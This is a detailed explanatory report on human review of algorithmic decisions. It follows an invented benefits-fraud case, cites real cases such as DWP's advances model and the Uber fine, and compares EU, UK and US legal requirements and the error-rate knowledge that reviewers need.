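# Human review of algorithmic decisions: what reviewers need to know and when they need outside experts

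## What is human review of an algorithmic decision, and when does it take place?

In human review of an algorithmic decision, a person with the power to change the decision examines it. An algorithmic decision here means a decision about a person that software makes, or that a human makes using a score, flag or recommendation from software. Public bodies and companies use such software to decide who receives a benefit, gets a job interview or may borrow money, and hospitals use it to help read scans. Laws in many places rely on a human reviewer to catch mistakes. In this report, the deciding organisation is the public body or company that uses the system and answers for the decision, and the vendor is the company that builds or sells the system.

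What a reviewer can achieve depends a good deal on when the review happens. This is easiest to see by following one case from start to finish.

### A claim in a benefits office

In an invented example, a city benefits office pays housing support and uses vendor software to flag possibly fraudulent claims. Joan Pell, who works in a school kitchen, applies by entering her rent, household and wages in an online form, and the software adds income data from the tax authority. During the year her employer moved its payroll to a sister company, so the tax data list two employers and count the same wages twice. Pell has correctly declared one job. The mistake is still easy to fix at this stage. If the form showed Pell the imported figure, she could dispute it and a clerk could correct the record.

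The software then compares the claim with past claims, some of which staff had found fraudulent, and produces a score between 0 and 100. Pell gets 78, mostly because she declared half the income recorded in the tax data. Nobody in the office takes part in this step. People shaped the score months earlier, when they chose the past cases and the data fields. Staff can now change it only by correcting the data and running the claim again.

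The office flags any claim that scores 70 or above and holds it for a caseworker. Claims below that threshold are paid straight away. A manager can move the threshold, but only for everyone at once. Lowering it catches more fraud but also delays more honest claimants. A flag is only a reason to look at a claim. In its press release *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) makes this point about the flags that banks will raise on some benefit accounts: "A flag does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing."

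The caseworker who opens Pell's claim has more options than anyone earlier in the process. She can ask for payslips, ring the employer, clear the flag, pay part of the claim or refuse it. Suppose she has a long queue, sees the income gap at the top of her screen and refuses. Until the decision letter goes out, she or a supervisor can withdraw the refusal with only a delay for Pell. Once the letter arrives, Pell has to act, with her rent due. If it mentions only "undeclared income", she won't learn from it that the tax data list a second employer, which is the one thing she could easily disprove.

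Pell asks for an internal review. A second officer, who had no part in the refusal, can look at new evidence and replace the decision. If he upholds the refusal, Pell can appeal to a tribunal outside the office, which can usually set the refusal aside or replace it with its own decision. But the tribunal decides only Pell's claim, so the software will go on counting her colleagues' wages twice until somebody notices that the cases share the same error.

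### Four points of review

Pell's caseworker provided human involvement, which means taking part in a decision before it is applied to the person. The second officer provided human intervention, which means reconsidering a decision at the request of the person affected. The tribunal heard an outside appeal. Nobody in the story monitored the system as a whole by looking across many claims for errors that can't be seen in a single file.

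The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, also separates involvement from intervention. In its draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a decision counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and human intervention is one of the safeguards for people who have received such a decision. Involvement can reach every flagged claimant before any harm occurs, whereas intervention reaches only those who know they can ask for it and have the energy to do so. An advantage of intervention is that the reviewer hears the claimant's side.

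The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, regards review before the output takes effect as potentially the most consequential kind, because the reviewer can still prevent the harm. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that a human's presence alone is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes. The definition in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) requires the human to have both the competence and the authority to change the output. The paper also distinguishes supervisory control from advisory control. Under supervisory control, the system decides and a human monitors all its decisions, or only those in which it has low confidence. Under advisory control, a human weighs the system's output and decides. Pell's caseworker has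 an advisory arrangement, but claims below the threshold are paid without human review.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a real system similar to the invented one to check requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first instalment of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. DWP's transparency record *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes software that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to an employee, who decides whether to pay. Unlike Pell's caseworker, this employee sees no risk rating and does not know that the model made the referral. The department also mixes in control cases, partly to counter human bias. A claimant who disagrees with the decision uses the ordinary appeal route. The department entered "N/A" in the record's field for required training. Trendall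 (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that staff rejected around 7,000 of the flagged requests over three years.

In October 2026 a minister said, in an answer published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Presumably the department does not count a check before payment as an investigation.

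Monitoring the same model revealed patterns that no employee could have seen in a single request. For its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP compared how often the model referred people from different groups with how often staff then confirmed fraud. The model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, but staff were no more likely to reject the referred requests from non-UK nationals. Compared with people aged 35 to 44, some older age groups were more likely to be referred, but their referrals were less likely to be correct. DWP kept the model in use and decided to retrain it.

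That exercise was limited because the department had enough data on only one legally protected characteristic, age. It also counted fraud as "confirmed" when an employee had refused the request, so mistakes that employees made consistently would be counted as correct decisions. Monitoring therefore depends on the quality of the individual reviews.

Outsiders can also monitor a model. The IMA (2026), a British body that oversees the rights of EU citizens in the country, visited DWP, saw confidential data and was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This is compatible with the higher referral rate, since other facts about a claim can correlate with nationality and raise the score.

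### Kinds of system and the terms that go with them

The simplest systems apply fixed rules, such as "Flag the claim if declared income is more than 20% below the tax figure." A reviewer can read this rule, check the two figures and ask whether the rule fits the law. Even a simple rule can cause harm if nobody makes these checks. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax data with the income that benefit recipients had reported, and often issued debt notices for discrepancies without adequate human checks, according to the EDPS.

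A statistical system, such as the one that scored Pell, learns patterns from past cases. Its score reflects how closely a claim resembles those that staff previously judged fraudulent. Pell's score of 78 can be read as a 78% chance of fraud only if someone has checked that about 78 in 100 claims with that score turn out to be fraudulent.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce text. In the benefits office, one might draft an assessment from Pell's documents for the caseworker to sign. The draft may be a fluent paragraph with no score or threshold, and it can include a figure that appears in none of the documents or omit the payslip that decides the case. The caseworker can find such an error only by checking the documents. Studying the model would hardly help her, because large language models have billions of parameters, or adjustable numbers, and even experts struggle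 to interpret how they work.

Pell's flag is a false positive, because the system marked her as a likely fraudster and she is not one. A false negative is the opposite error, such as a fraudulent claim that scores 40 and goes to payment. Caseworkers in her office see false positives every day but almost never see a false negative, because claims below the threshold do not reach them. One use of control cases like DWP's is that they can reveal false negatives, since they include requests the model did not pick. Reviewers also need to know roughly how often a closer look finds anything. In DWP's Targeted Case Reviews, which check existing Universal Credit claims, staff found 20% of the claims they reviewed in 2024-25 incorrect, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the NAO, Britain's public spending auditor. DWP has since begun testing a machine-learning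 model that helps choose claims for these reviews, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

Some systems attach a confidence score, which measures how certain the system's calculation is. A claim can have a high risk score and a low confidence score. Other systems supply an explanation of what drove the output. For Pell, it might read "income mismatch; two employers". This would show the caseworker where to look, but it explains only why the score is high. The caseworker would need information from outside the software to tell whether the tax data are correct.

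An override occurs when a reviewer departs from the system's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the output without enough checking, and it is hard to diagnose from the acceptance rate alone. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers could have been deferring to the system, or its recommendations could have been good. Telling these apart would require knowing how often officers followed recommendations that were wrong.

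### Three kinds of knowledge

The caseworker needs three kinds of knowledge to catch the error in Pell's file, and people who have one kind often lack the others.

One thing a reviewer needs is knowledge of the subject matter, in this case how people earn, rent and live. If Pell's file shows two employers with identical wages, a caseworker who has seen payroll transfers before will suspect a duplicate, while one who hasn't will wrongly conclude that Pell hid a second job. Training on the software wouldn't correct that mistake. In medicine or lending, the reviewer may need the knowledge of a radiologist or a credit specialist.

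Reviewers also need to know what data the system uses, what its output means and where it tends to fail. Without this knowledge, Pell's caseworker may believe that she has two pieces of evidence, a high score and an income gap, when the gap produced the score. A real example comes from the Basque Country, where courts use EPV-R, a tool first developed for police officers that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS notes that judges and officers there reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its results and were unsure how to use the scores. In some instances they followed the scores without critical evaluation, even though they knew the law and had dealt with violence cases before.

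The last kind is knowledge of law and procedure, such as what the office must prove, what it must ask the claimant before refusing and what the letter must contain. Decisions made without this knowledge can be undone even when no algorithm is involved. DWP withdrew almost 200 non-criminal fines it issued between 2023 and 2025, and blamed procedural errors and "insufficient evidence", according to Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026). A caseworker who treats a score of 78 as proof makes the same sort of mistake.

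Reviewers who know enough to correct a decision may still not do so. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the formal power to override it. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, and that heavy workloads and limited training also made them less likely. In the Robodebt case, it reports that staff knew enough to stop wrong notices and in theory had the power to do so, but management pressed them for volume.

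### Reviewability

Even a capable and willing reviewer can examine only what somebody has recorded. If the benefits office kept only the score and the refusal, the second officer and the tribunal could not find out which tax data the software imported or what the caseworker looked at. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) calls a decision process reviewable when the people responsible for it keep suitable records at every technical and organisational stage, so that others can assess both a single decision and the process as a whole.

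The idea comes from English administrative law, under which judges reviewing a public body's decision mostly ask whether the process was lawful, not whether the decision was right. They check whether the official considered everything relevant and relied on nothing irrelevant or factually wrong. A judge can often do this without understanding how a model works internally, by looking at which data went in and what a human did with the result. Because many faults lie outside the model, in the purpose someone chose for it or the way staff use it, Cobbe and colleagues think that explaining the model is too narrow a remedy. They divide the process into four stages, which would look like this in Pell's case.

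| Stage | Records that Cobbe and colleagues propose | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Purpose, impact assessment, purchase terms | Why the office wanted a fraud score; what the vendor must disclose |
| Model building | Origin of the data, choices in preparing them, test results | Which past claims counted as fraud; how the software treats a change of employer |
| Decision-making | Inputs, outputs, what staff saw and did, what followed | The imported tax figure, the 78, the caseworker's checks, the letter |
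| Investigation | Audits, their findings, disclosures to outsiders | Earlier complaints about duplicate wages and the office's response |

They insist that records of decisions show what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from the manual. For example, the office's procedure may require staff to call a claimant before any refusal, but only a call log would show that nobody called Pell.

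Thousands of pages of system logs may help a tribunal no more than having no logs at all, and detailed files on benefit claimants create a privacy risk. Cobbe and colleagues therefore call for information that is accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the particular reviewer. They propose a framework but do not test whether reviewers who have such records catch more errors, and they leave the choice of records in each setting to further research.

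Records can also exist but be withheld from the public. DWP withheld 17 fields of its transparency record for the advances model, many of them about data, because, according to Trendall, it feared the details would help fraudsters. That concern is plausible for any fraud system, but withholding the fields means the department's staff can examine details that a claimant and her adviser cannot see in the public record.

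## What does the law require of a reviewer?

Suppose Joan Pell's caseworker had seen the score of 78 and refused the claim without opening the file. Pell's lawyer would ask whether a human had made the decision. Data protection law in the EU, Britain and California has special rules for decisions that software makes alone, and an organisation can't escape them by adding a person who can't judge the output or has no power to change it. So the reviewer's competence helps determine which rules apply. The EU's AI Act directly requires the deciding organisation to give the review to competent people.

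### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

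The article doesn't describe the human it relies on. Europe's data protection authorities tried to in guidelines they adopted in February 2018. Under the guidelines, oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and must come from someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision" who considers all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result doesn't meet this standard. The organisation should also record how far a human takes part and at what stage. But the guidelines don't define competence or set a required qualification or amount of training.

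Two national regulators have gone further, though only in advice. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a post by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), splits the test into four parts. The first is formal power, which the post calls "competence". That term is confusing because the 2018 guidelines list competence next to authority, so there it must mean ability. A prison officer who handles a prisoner's parole request, for instance, is not a reviewer, however well he knows the prisoner, because he has no formal power to change the software's estimate of reoffending or the judge's decision based on it.

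Reviewers also need relevant training. In the AEPD's example, disputing an automated diagnosis requires a health professional in the relevant specialty. Few regulators are this specific about the level of knowledge they expect.

The reviewer also needs independence. An employer that has paid a lot for a system may discourage staff from questioning it, cap the number of decisions they can dispute or make work difficult for staff who raise objections. Finally, the reviewer needs resources such as information, suitable software and time. The AEPD gives the example of someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. That is 21 pages a minute, too fast for the person's qualifications to make much difference.

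The Dutch authority's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), focuses on what a human can add. In one example, an algorithm treats an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud, but a person recognises a misplaced comma. In another, software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but the reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. A reviewer who cannot consider such facts may not be exercising meaningful control, and the decision could still count as solely automated.

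The draft also discusses reviewers' confidence, which formal training may not provide. For example, an interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the applicant's cover letter a 9. The interviewer may doubt her judgement because she finds it harder to explain than a number. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens doesn't assume that she is right, since people have biases too. It offers organisations questions to consider, such as whether reviewers can correct or disregard data in the algorithm, but warns against treating them as a checklist. It also acknowledges that nobody has fully defined what makes human involvement meaningful.

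### A score that settles the matter

The EU's Court of Justice took up a related problem in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and supplies them to lenders. A person whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA for information about the score, and the company argued that it had decided nothing, because the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant would fall into a gap: the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to. (In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court considered what explanation people can demand.)

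SCHUFA matters for reviewers because a score may decide a loan application even when the lender's employee is well trained and has full power to approve the loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The judgment doesn't specify how often a lender would have to depart from the score for its own decision to count. A fixed percentage would make little sense because, as with VioGén, a high rate of agreement may only mean that the scores are good.

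### The Uber fine

The Dutch authority applied Article 22 to much simpler facts in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. Software had tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected suspected fraud, and low ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation. Drivers with blocked accounts could not take rides and so lost income. The Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority, which had received the original complaint and cooperated in the investigation.

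Press reports differ on the dates. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) gives 2020 to 2022, but the regulator's statement, quoted in *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026), gives 2018 to 2022. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, and said that Uber had since stopped the violations.

Uber called the fine disproportionate. It told reporters that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026). In Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts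 the regulator's finding. It also says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of the company's 2025 turnover, while the legal maximum is 4%.

The case is clear that a human had to look at the deactivations before they took effect, and that a chance to complain afterwards would not have been a substitute. PPC Land quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying that they "should have been looked at first by a human being". The fine reveals little about how competent a reviewer must be, because the regulator found no reviewer whose competence it could assess. That could change on appeal. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) predicts that courts and regulators will look to the case for the boundary between a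 flag that a person considers and one that a person merely approves. They will get an answer only if the judges accept that somebody at Uber did look at the permanent deactivations, and then have to ask what that person did.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposal would let a company leave a decision to software even where a human could have made it.

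### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act splits responsibility for human oversight between the vendor and the organisation that makes the decision. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. Pell's claim would probably fall under public benefits if she lived in the EU.

Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In proportion to the circumstances, the design must enable those people to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. This is the most detailed list of abilities in any of these laws, but it sets requirements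 for the system's design. A vendor could meet them with a well-designed screen and good instructions even if a customer assigned an untrained temp to review the output.

Article 26(2) requires the deciding organisation to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The Act doesn't define these terms. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* points out that a system may count as high-risk even if a human formally decides. An organisation therefore can't avoid the duty by having an employee sign each decision.

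Article 14(5) is stricter and covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Before the organisation acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each verify and confirm it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. An inspector can easily check the number of reviewers, but the rule leaves their competence as vague as in Article 26, so two people with the same gap in their knowledge can confirm the same wrong match.

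These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of that year, postponed them. The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

Article 4, on AI literacy, covers systems of every risk level. In the version that took effect in February 2025, vendors and deciding organisations had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who deal with AI, taking account of the staff's knowledge and experience and the setting. The Commission proposed in its omnibus to remove this duty from companies and have governments encourage literacy instead, so organisations should check the amended text before they rely on the 2025 wording. General literacy would not have taught Pell's caseworker how her office's software treats a change of employer.

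### Britain's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance and sets expectations*. An organisation may now let software alone make most kinds of significant decision if it tells people about the decisions, lets them comment on and contest them, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

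Article 22A makes "meaningful human involvement" the statutory test, and the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 sets out five criteria for it in the chapter ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The human should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
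- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors.

The criteria apply to every decision, so checking an occasional sample isn't enough. The people left out of the sample would get a decision with no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must review each decision before the organisation applies it to the person.

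In its guidance, the ICO uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for what it expects organisations to do unless they can comply in another way. The draft uses "must" for active involvement and "should" for suitable training.

Another chapter, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), says that a reviewer who handles a request for human intervention needs similar qualities and should see all the data the system used, as well as any new evidence from the person. The organisation must act within a month, or three months if the request is complex. This chapter asks the reviewer to understand the system's outputs, limitations and risks but doesn't mention its logic. The difference may be unintentional. If it's deliberate, the ICO expects less technical knowledge from the person who hears a challenge than from the one who takes part in the original decision. That seems the wrong way round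 when the challenge is about how the system reached its result.

The consultation on the draft closed in May 2026. A law firm writing on Mondaq expected the final version that summer, but it had apparently not appeared by 13 November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed "forthcoming" guidance on AI and automated decisions among the regulator's next steps. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice, which is expected in 2027, according to Mondaq. The code will have more force than ordinary guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as "forthcoming" on 9 November.

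### What British employers were doing

The ICO has compared its test with practice in recruitment. It spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most believed their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the candidates' scores and chose whom to take forward. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that managers with many applications concentrated on the high scorers and were unlikely to read what the low scorers had written. A single hiring round could therefore combine human decisions about the successful candidates with automated rejections of the others.

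In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool sorts candidates into red, amber and green. The manager can see everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but she reviews the green candidates, perhaps some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager had the training, access and authority to review them properly and rejected each candidate herself.

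Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is across the economy. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff reported that they automated rejections entirely. Zinc has an interest in the market, so I would put less weight on its figure than on the ICO's own evidence.

Employers can now either make sure that a human properly considers every candidate or accept that the software decides and offer the safeguards. The second option is lawful in Britain and may be more honest than a review that nobody has time to do properly.

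### The United States

The United States has no equivalent of the GDPR, and the rules depend on who is deciding and where. California's privacy regulator has adopted regulations for businesses that use automated decision-making technology to make significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. Businesses that already use the technology must comply by 1 January 2027. They must give people notice before using it, explain it on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

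A company falls outside these California rules if a human is sufficiently involved in the decision. That person must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A loan officer who mistakes a risk score for a percentage chance of default, for example, doesn't know how to interpret the output. The regulations don't require her to know how often the system is wrong or which groups its errors affect, although it would be hard to use a score well without some idea of both.

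Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. AI is "high-impact" under the memorandum if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious consequences for people. Agencies must train and assess the staff who operate such systems so that they can interpret and act on the output. Agencies must also ensure suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer a timely human review to people harmed by a decision. An agency that can't meet the memorandum's minimum practices must stop using the system or obtain a waiver from its chief AI officer.

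Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have let people appeal adverse decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, with human review "if technically feasible", but it did not specify what the reviewer had to know. Legislators postponed its start to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, passed a replacement, SB 26-189, which is due to take effect in January 2027.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Knowledge | Authority | Timing | If the reviewer falls short |
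|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and 2018 guidelines | "Competence", undefined | To change the decision | During the decision; also on request under some exceptions | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Capacities, limits, automation bias, meaning of the output | To disregard, reverse or stop | While the system is in use | The deciding organisation breaches its duty |
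| UK Articles 22A to 22D and ICO draft | Logic, outputs, limitations, risks | To alter the decision | Before it applies; also on request | The organisation must provide the safeguards |
| California regulations | How to interpret and use the output | To make or change the decision | When the business decides | Notice, opt-out and access rules apply |
| OMB M-25-21 | Enough to interpret and act on the output | Suited to the use | During use; timely review afterwards where appropriate | The agency must stop or obtain a waiver |

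The rules in the last column affect how organisations behave. Under the GDPR, the British rules and the Californian ones, a company gains by claiming that its reviewers are competent, because the claim takes it outside the rules on automated decisions. A rejected applicant can't easily dispute this claim, because she receives a decision that appears to come from a human, with no notice that software was involved and no offer of human intervention. In Dutch survey research reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

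### How much competence is enough?

All these texts require some competence, but they make it hard to tell whether a particular reviewer has enough. Suppose Pell's caseworker took a half-day course on the fraud software, can read the score and has the authority to clear any flag. If the course covered what the score means, she might pass California's test (though it wouldn't apply to a public office). Under the ICO's draft, she would also have to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. That could mean knowing the false positive rate, or how the software handles duplicate wages, or only that it is sometimes wrong. Two inspectors relying on the same sentence could disagree about whether the half-day course is enough.

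Proving competence is harder still. The ICO wants organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved. Such a record can show that the caseworker opened the file and spent nine minutes on it, but not that she understood the score, and a training certificate proves only that she attended. The ICO also wants organisations to monitor the outcomes of reviews that people request, since frequent reversals may point to a faulty system, but a low reversal rate doesn't prove that the reviewers are competent. OMB's requirement to assess staff comes closest to a test of ability, but agencies decide for themselves what to assess and what counts as a pass. None of the five regimes requires the deciding organisation to show that its reviewers catch errors.

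Enforcement decisions so far haven't settled how much a reviewer must know. The Dutch authority found no human involvement at Uber, and the ICO found hiring managers who barely looked at low-scoring candidates, so neither regulator had to assess what reviewers knew. A harder case would involve a reviewer who reads every file carefully but misses what a better-informed colleague would have caught.

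There are good reasons for leaving the standard flexible. In one of the ICO's examples, a personnel manager reviews clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness. She needs to know very little about the software, whereas someone who disputes an automated diagnosis needs years of medical training. No fixed number of training hours would suit both. Systems also change, and a law that listed what reviewers must know about risk scores would be of little help to a caseworker checking a paragraph drafted by a language model. Organisations might also buy the required hours of training and do nothing more. In Britain, an employer that found the standard too expensive could lawfully drop human involvement and rely on the safeguards, so candidates would get a review only if they asked for one.

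I find this persuasive as an argument against requiring the same level of knowledge from every reviewer, but much weaker as a reason to excuse organisations from proving that their reviewers are competent. An organisation could set its own standard for each system, explain in writing why it suits the stakes, and then be required to show that its reviewers meet it. Parts of this approach already appear in official instruments: Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more training for decisions with greater impact, and the EDPS has published a checklist for oversight.

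Britain has the legal powers to be more specific. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement, and courts will give weight to the statutory code. If the code only repeats the five criteria, an employer will still be unable to tell in advance whether its hiring managers meet them.

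## What must a reviewer know about the system?

Under the ICO's draft, a reviewer should understand a system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. A benefits office has to turn these into specific facts that its caseworkers can learn, and it can sensibly choose the facts by asking which mistake each one would prevent. The AEPD has begun to specify such facts. It wants reviewers to be able to find out how the organisation collected the input data, what context the automated decision ignored, and what the system can and cannot do.

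### The facts and the mistakes they prevent

Joan Pell's caseworker should know that the office bought its fraud software to rank claims, so that a small team can check the most suspicious ones. A caseworker who thinks the software is meant to decide claims may refuse Pell's because she scored 78, or penalize her more harshly than someone who scored 71.

The caseworker should also know what the software predicts. The office wants to find fraud but has no complete record of it, so the data uses past staff decisions as a substitute. If those staff were quick to suspect anyone with two employers, the software would learn to give such people high fraud scores. A caseworker with the same suspicion would then take the flag as independent confirmation, even though it only reflects her colleagues' past decisions.

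A system's inputs can mislead a reviewer in a similar way. Rotterdam has used a model with 315 variables to score welfare recipients for fraud risk. According to a WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the variables included subjective observations, and some could act as proxies for ethnicity, although the model used neither ethnicity nor place of birth. A reviewer who reads an unfavourable remark in a file may not realise that it also helped produce the score.

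A reviewer also needs to know what the input data leave out. The tax data in Pell's file list the companies that paid wages, but they don't show that one company took over the other's payroll. If the caseworker doesn't know this, she may assume that the software has already ruled out innocent explanations. Her managers may not know either. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, contacted dozens of cities about such systems, and only Rotterdam handed over its model, source code and training data. The group warns that agencies do not necessarily understand the technology they use.

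The caseworker should know when a manager last changed the threshold, which is now 70. If it was 80 until last month, her queue now contains many weaker cases, with scores between 70 and 80. If she refused the same proportion as before, she would refuse more honest people.

A list of known failures would have helped Pell most. If an earlier complaint had revealed that the software counts wages twice after a payroll transfer, a one-line warning on the caseworker's screen could have prevented the same mistake. The EDPS wants training for reviewers to include real cases in which the system was wrong. One of its examples is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sometimes recommended unsuitable chemotherapy. The errors were especially worrying for rare cancers and unusual patients, which the system's training data had not covered adequately. A doctor who knew that would check the recommendations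 for those patients most carefully.

A list of known faults goes out of date when the vendor updates the software. An update may fix double counting but introduce a new fault with, say, holiday pay. A caseworker who doesn't know which version she is using will look for the old fault and miss the new one.

### How much a flag is worth

Error rates are easy to misread, even for people who are comfortable with percentages. Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 (2%) are fraudulent. The software flags 160 (80%) of the fraudulent claims and 980 (10%) of the 9,800 honest ones. This 10% is the false positive rate, the share of honest claims that the system wrongly flags.

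Of the 1,140 flags, then, only 160 are correct. That is 14%, and statisticians call it the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the trait sought. If *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *s* the share of those that the system flags and *f* the false positive rate, the positive predictive value is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098) = 0.14.

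The result is low because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate among honest claims produces many wrong flags. A caseworker who knows only that the software "catches 80% of fraud" might conclude that Pell is 80% likely to have committed fraud.

Overall accuracy would mislead her too. The software classifies 8,980 of the 10,000 claims correctly, so the vendor could truthfully advertise accuracy of almost 90%. Software that never flagged anyone would be correct on 98% of the claims. The vendor's tests may also have used a different mix of claims. If half the claims in the test were fraudulent, 89% of the same software's flags would have been correct.

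Human review improves on the 14%. Suppose caseworkers clear 70% of the wrong flags and, by mistake, 10% of the right ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 2% |
| Flagged by the software | 160 | 980 | 1,140 | 14% |
| Still flagged after review | 144 | 294 | 438 | 33% |

These caseworkers have spared 686 honest people a refusal and let 16 fraudulent claims through. Yet if the office refuses everyone who is still flagged, two in three refusals will be wrong. The caseworkers have overridden the software in 62% of the cases they saw, whereas perfect reviewers would have overridden it in 86%. A manager who doesn't know the positive predictive value might still think the caseworkers are far too lenient.

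The office could reach a similar figure by raising the threshold. If a threshold of 85 flagged half of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the honest ones, there would be 100 correct flags and 196 wrong ones, so 34% would be correct before any review. But the software would miss 100 fraudulent claims, compared with 56 under the lower threshold with review. The office has to decide which error is worse, and the caseworker should know what it decided. The EDPS suggests telling reviewers to watch for the error that does more harm in their setting.

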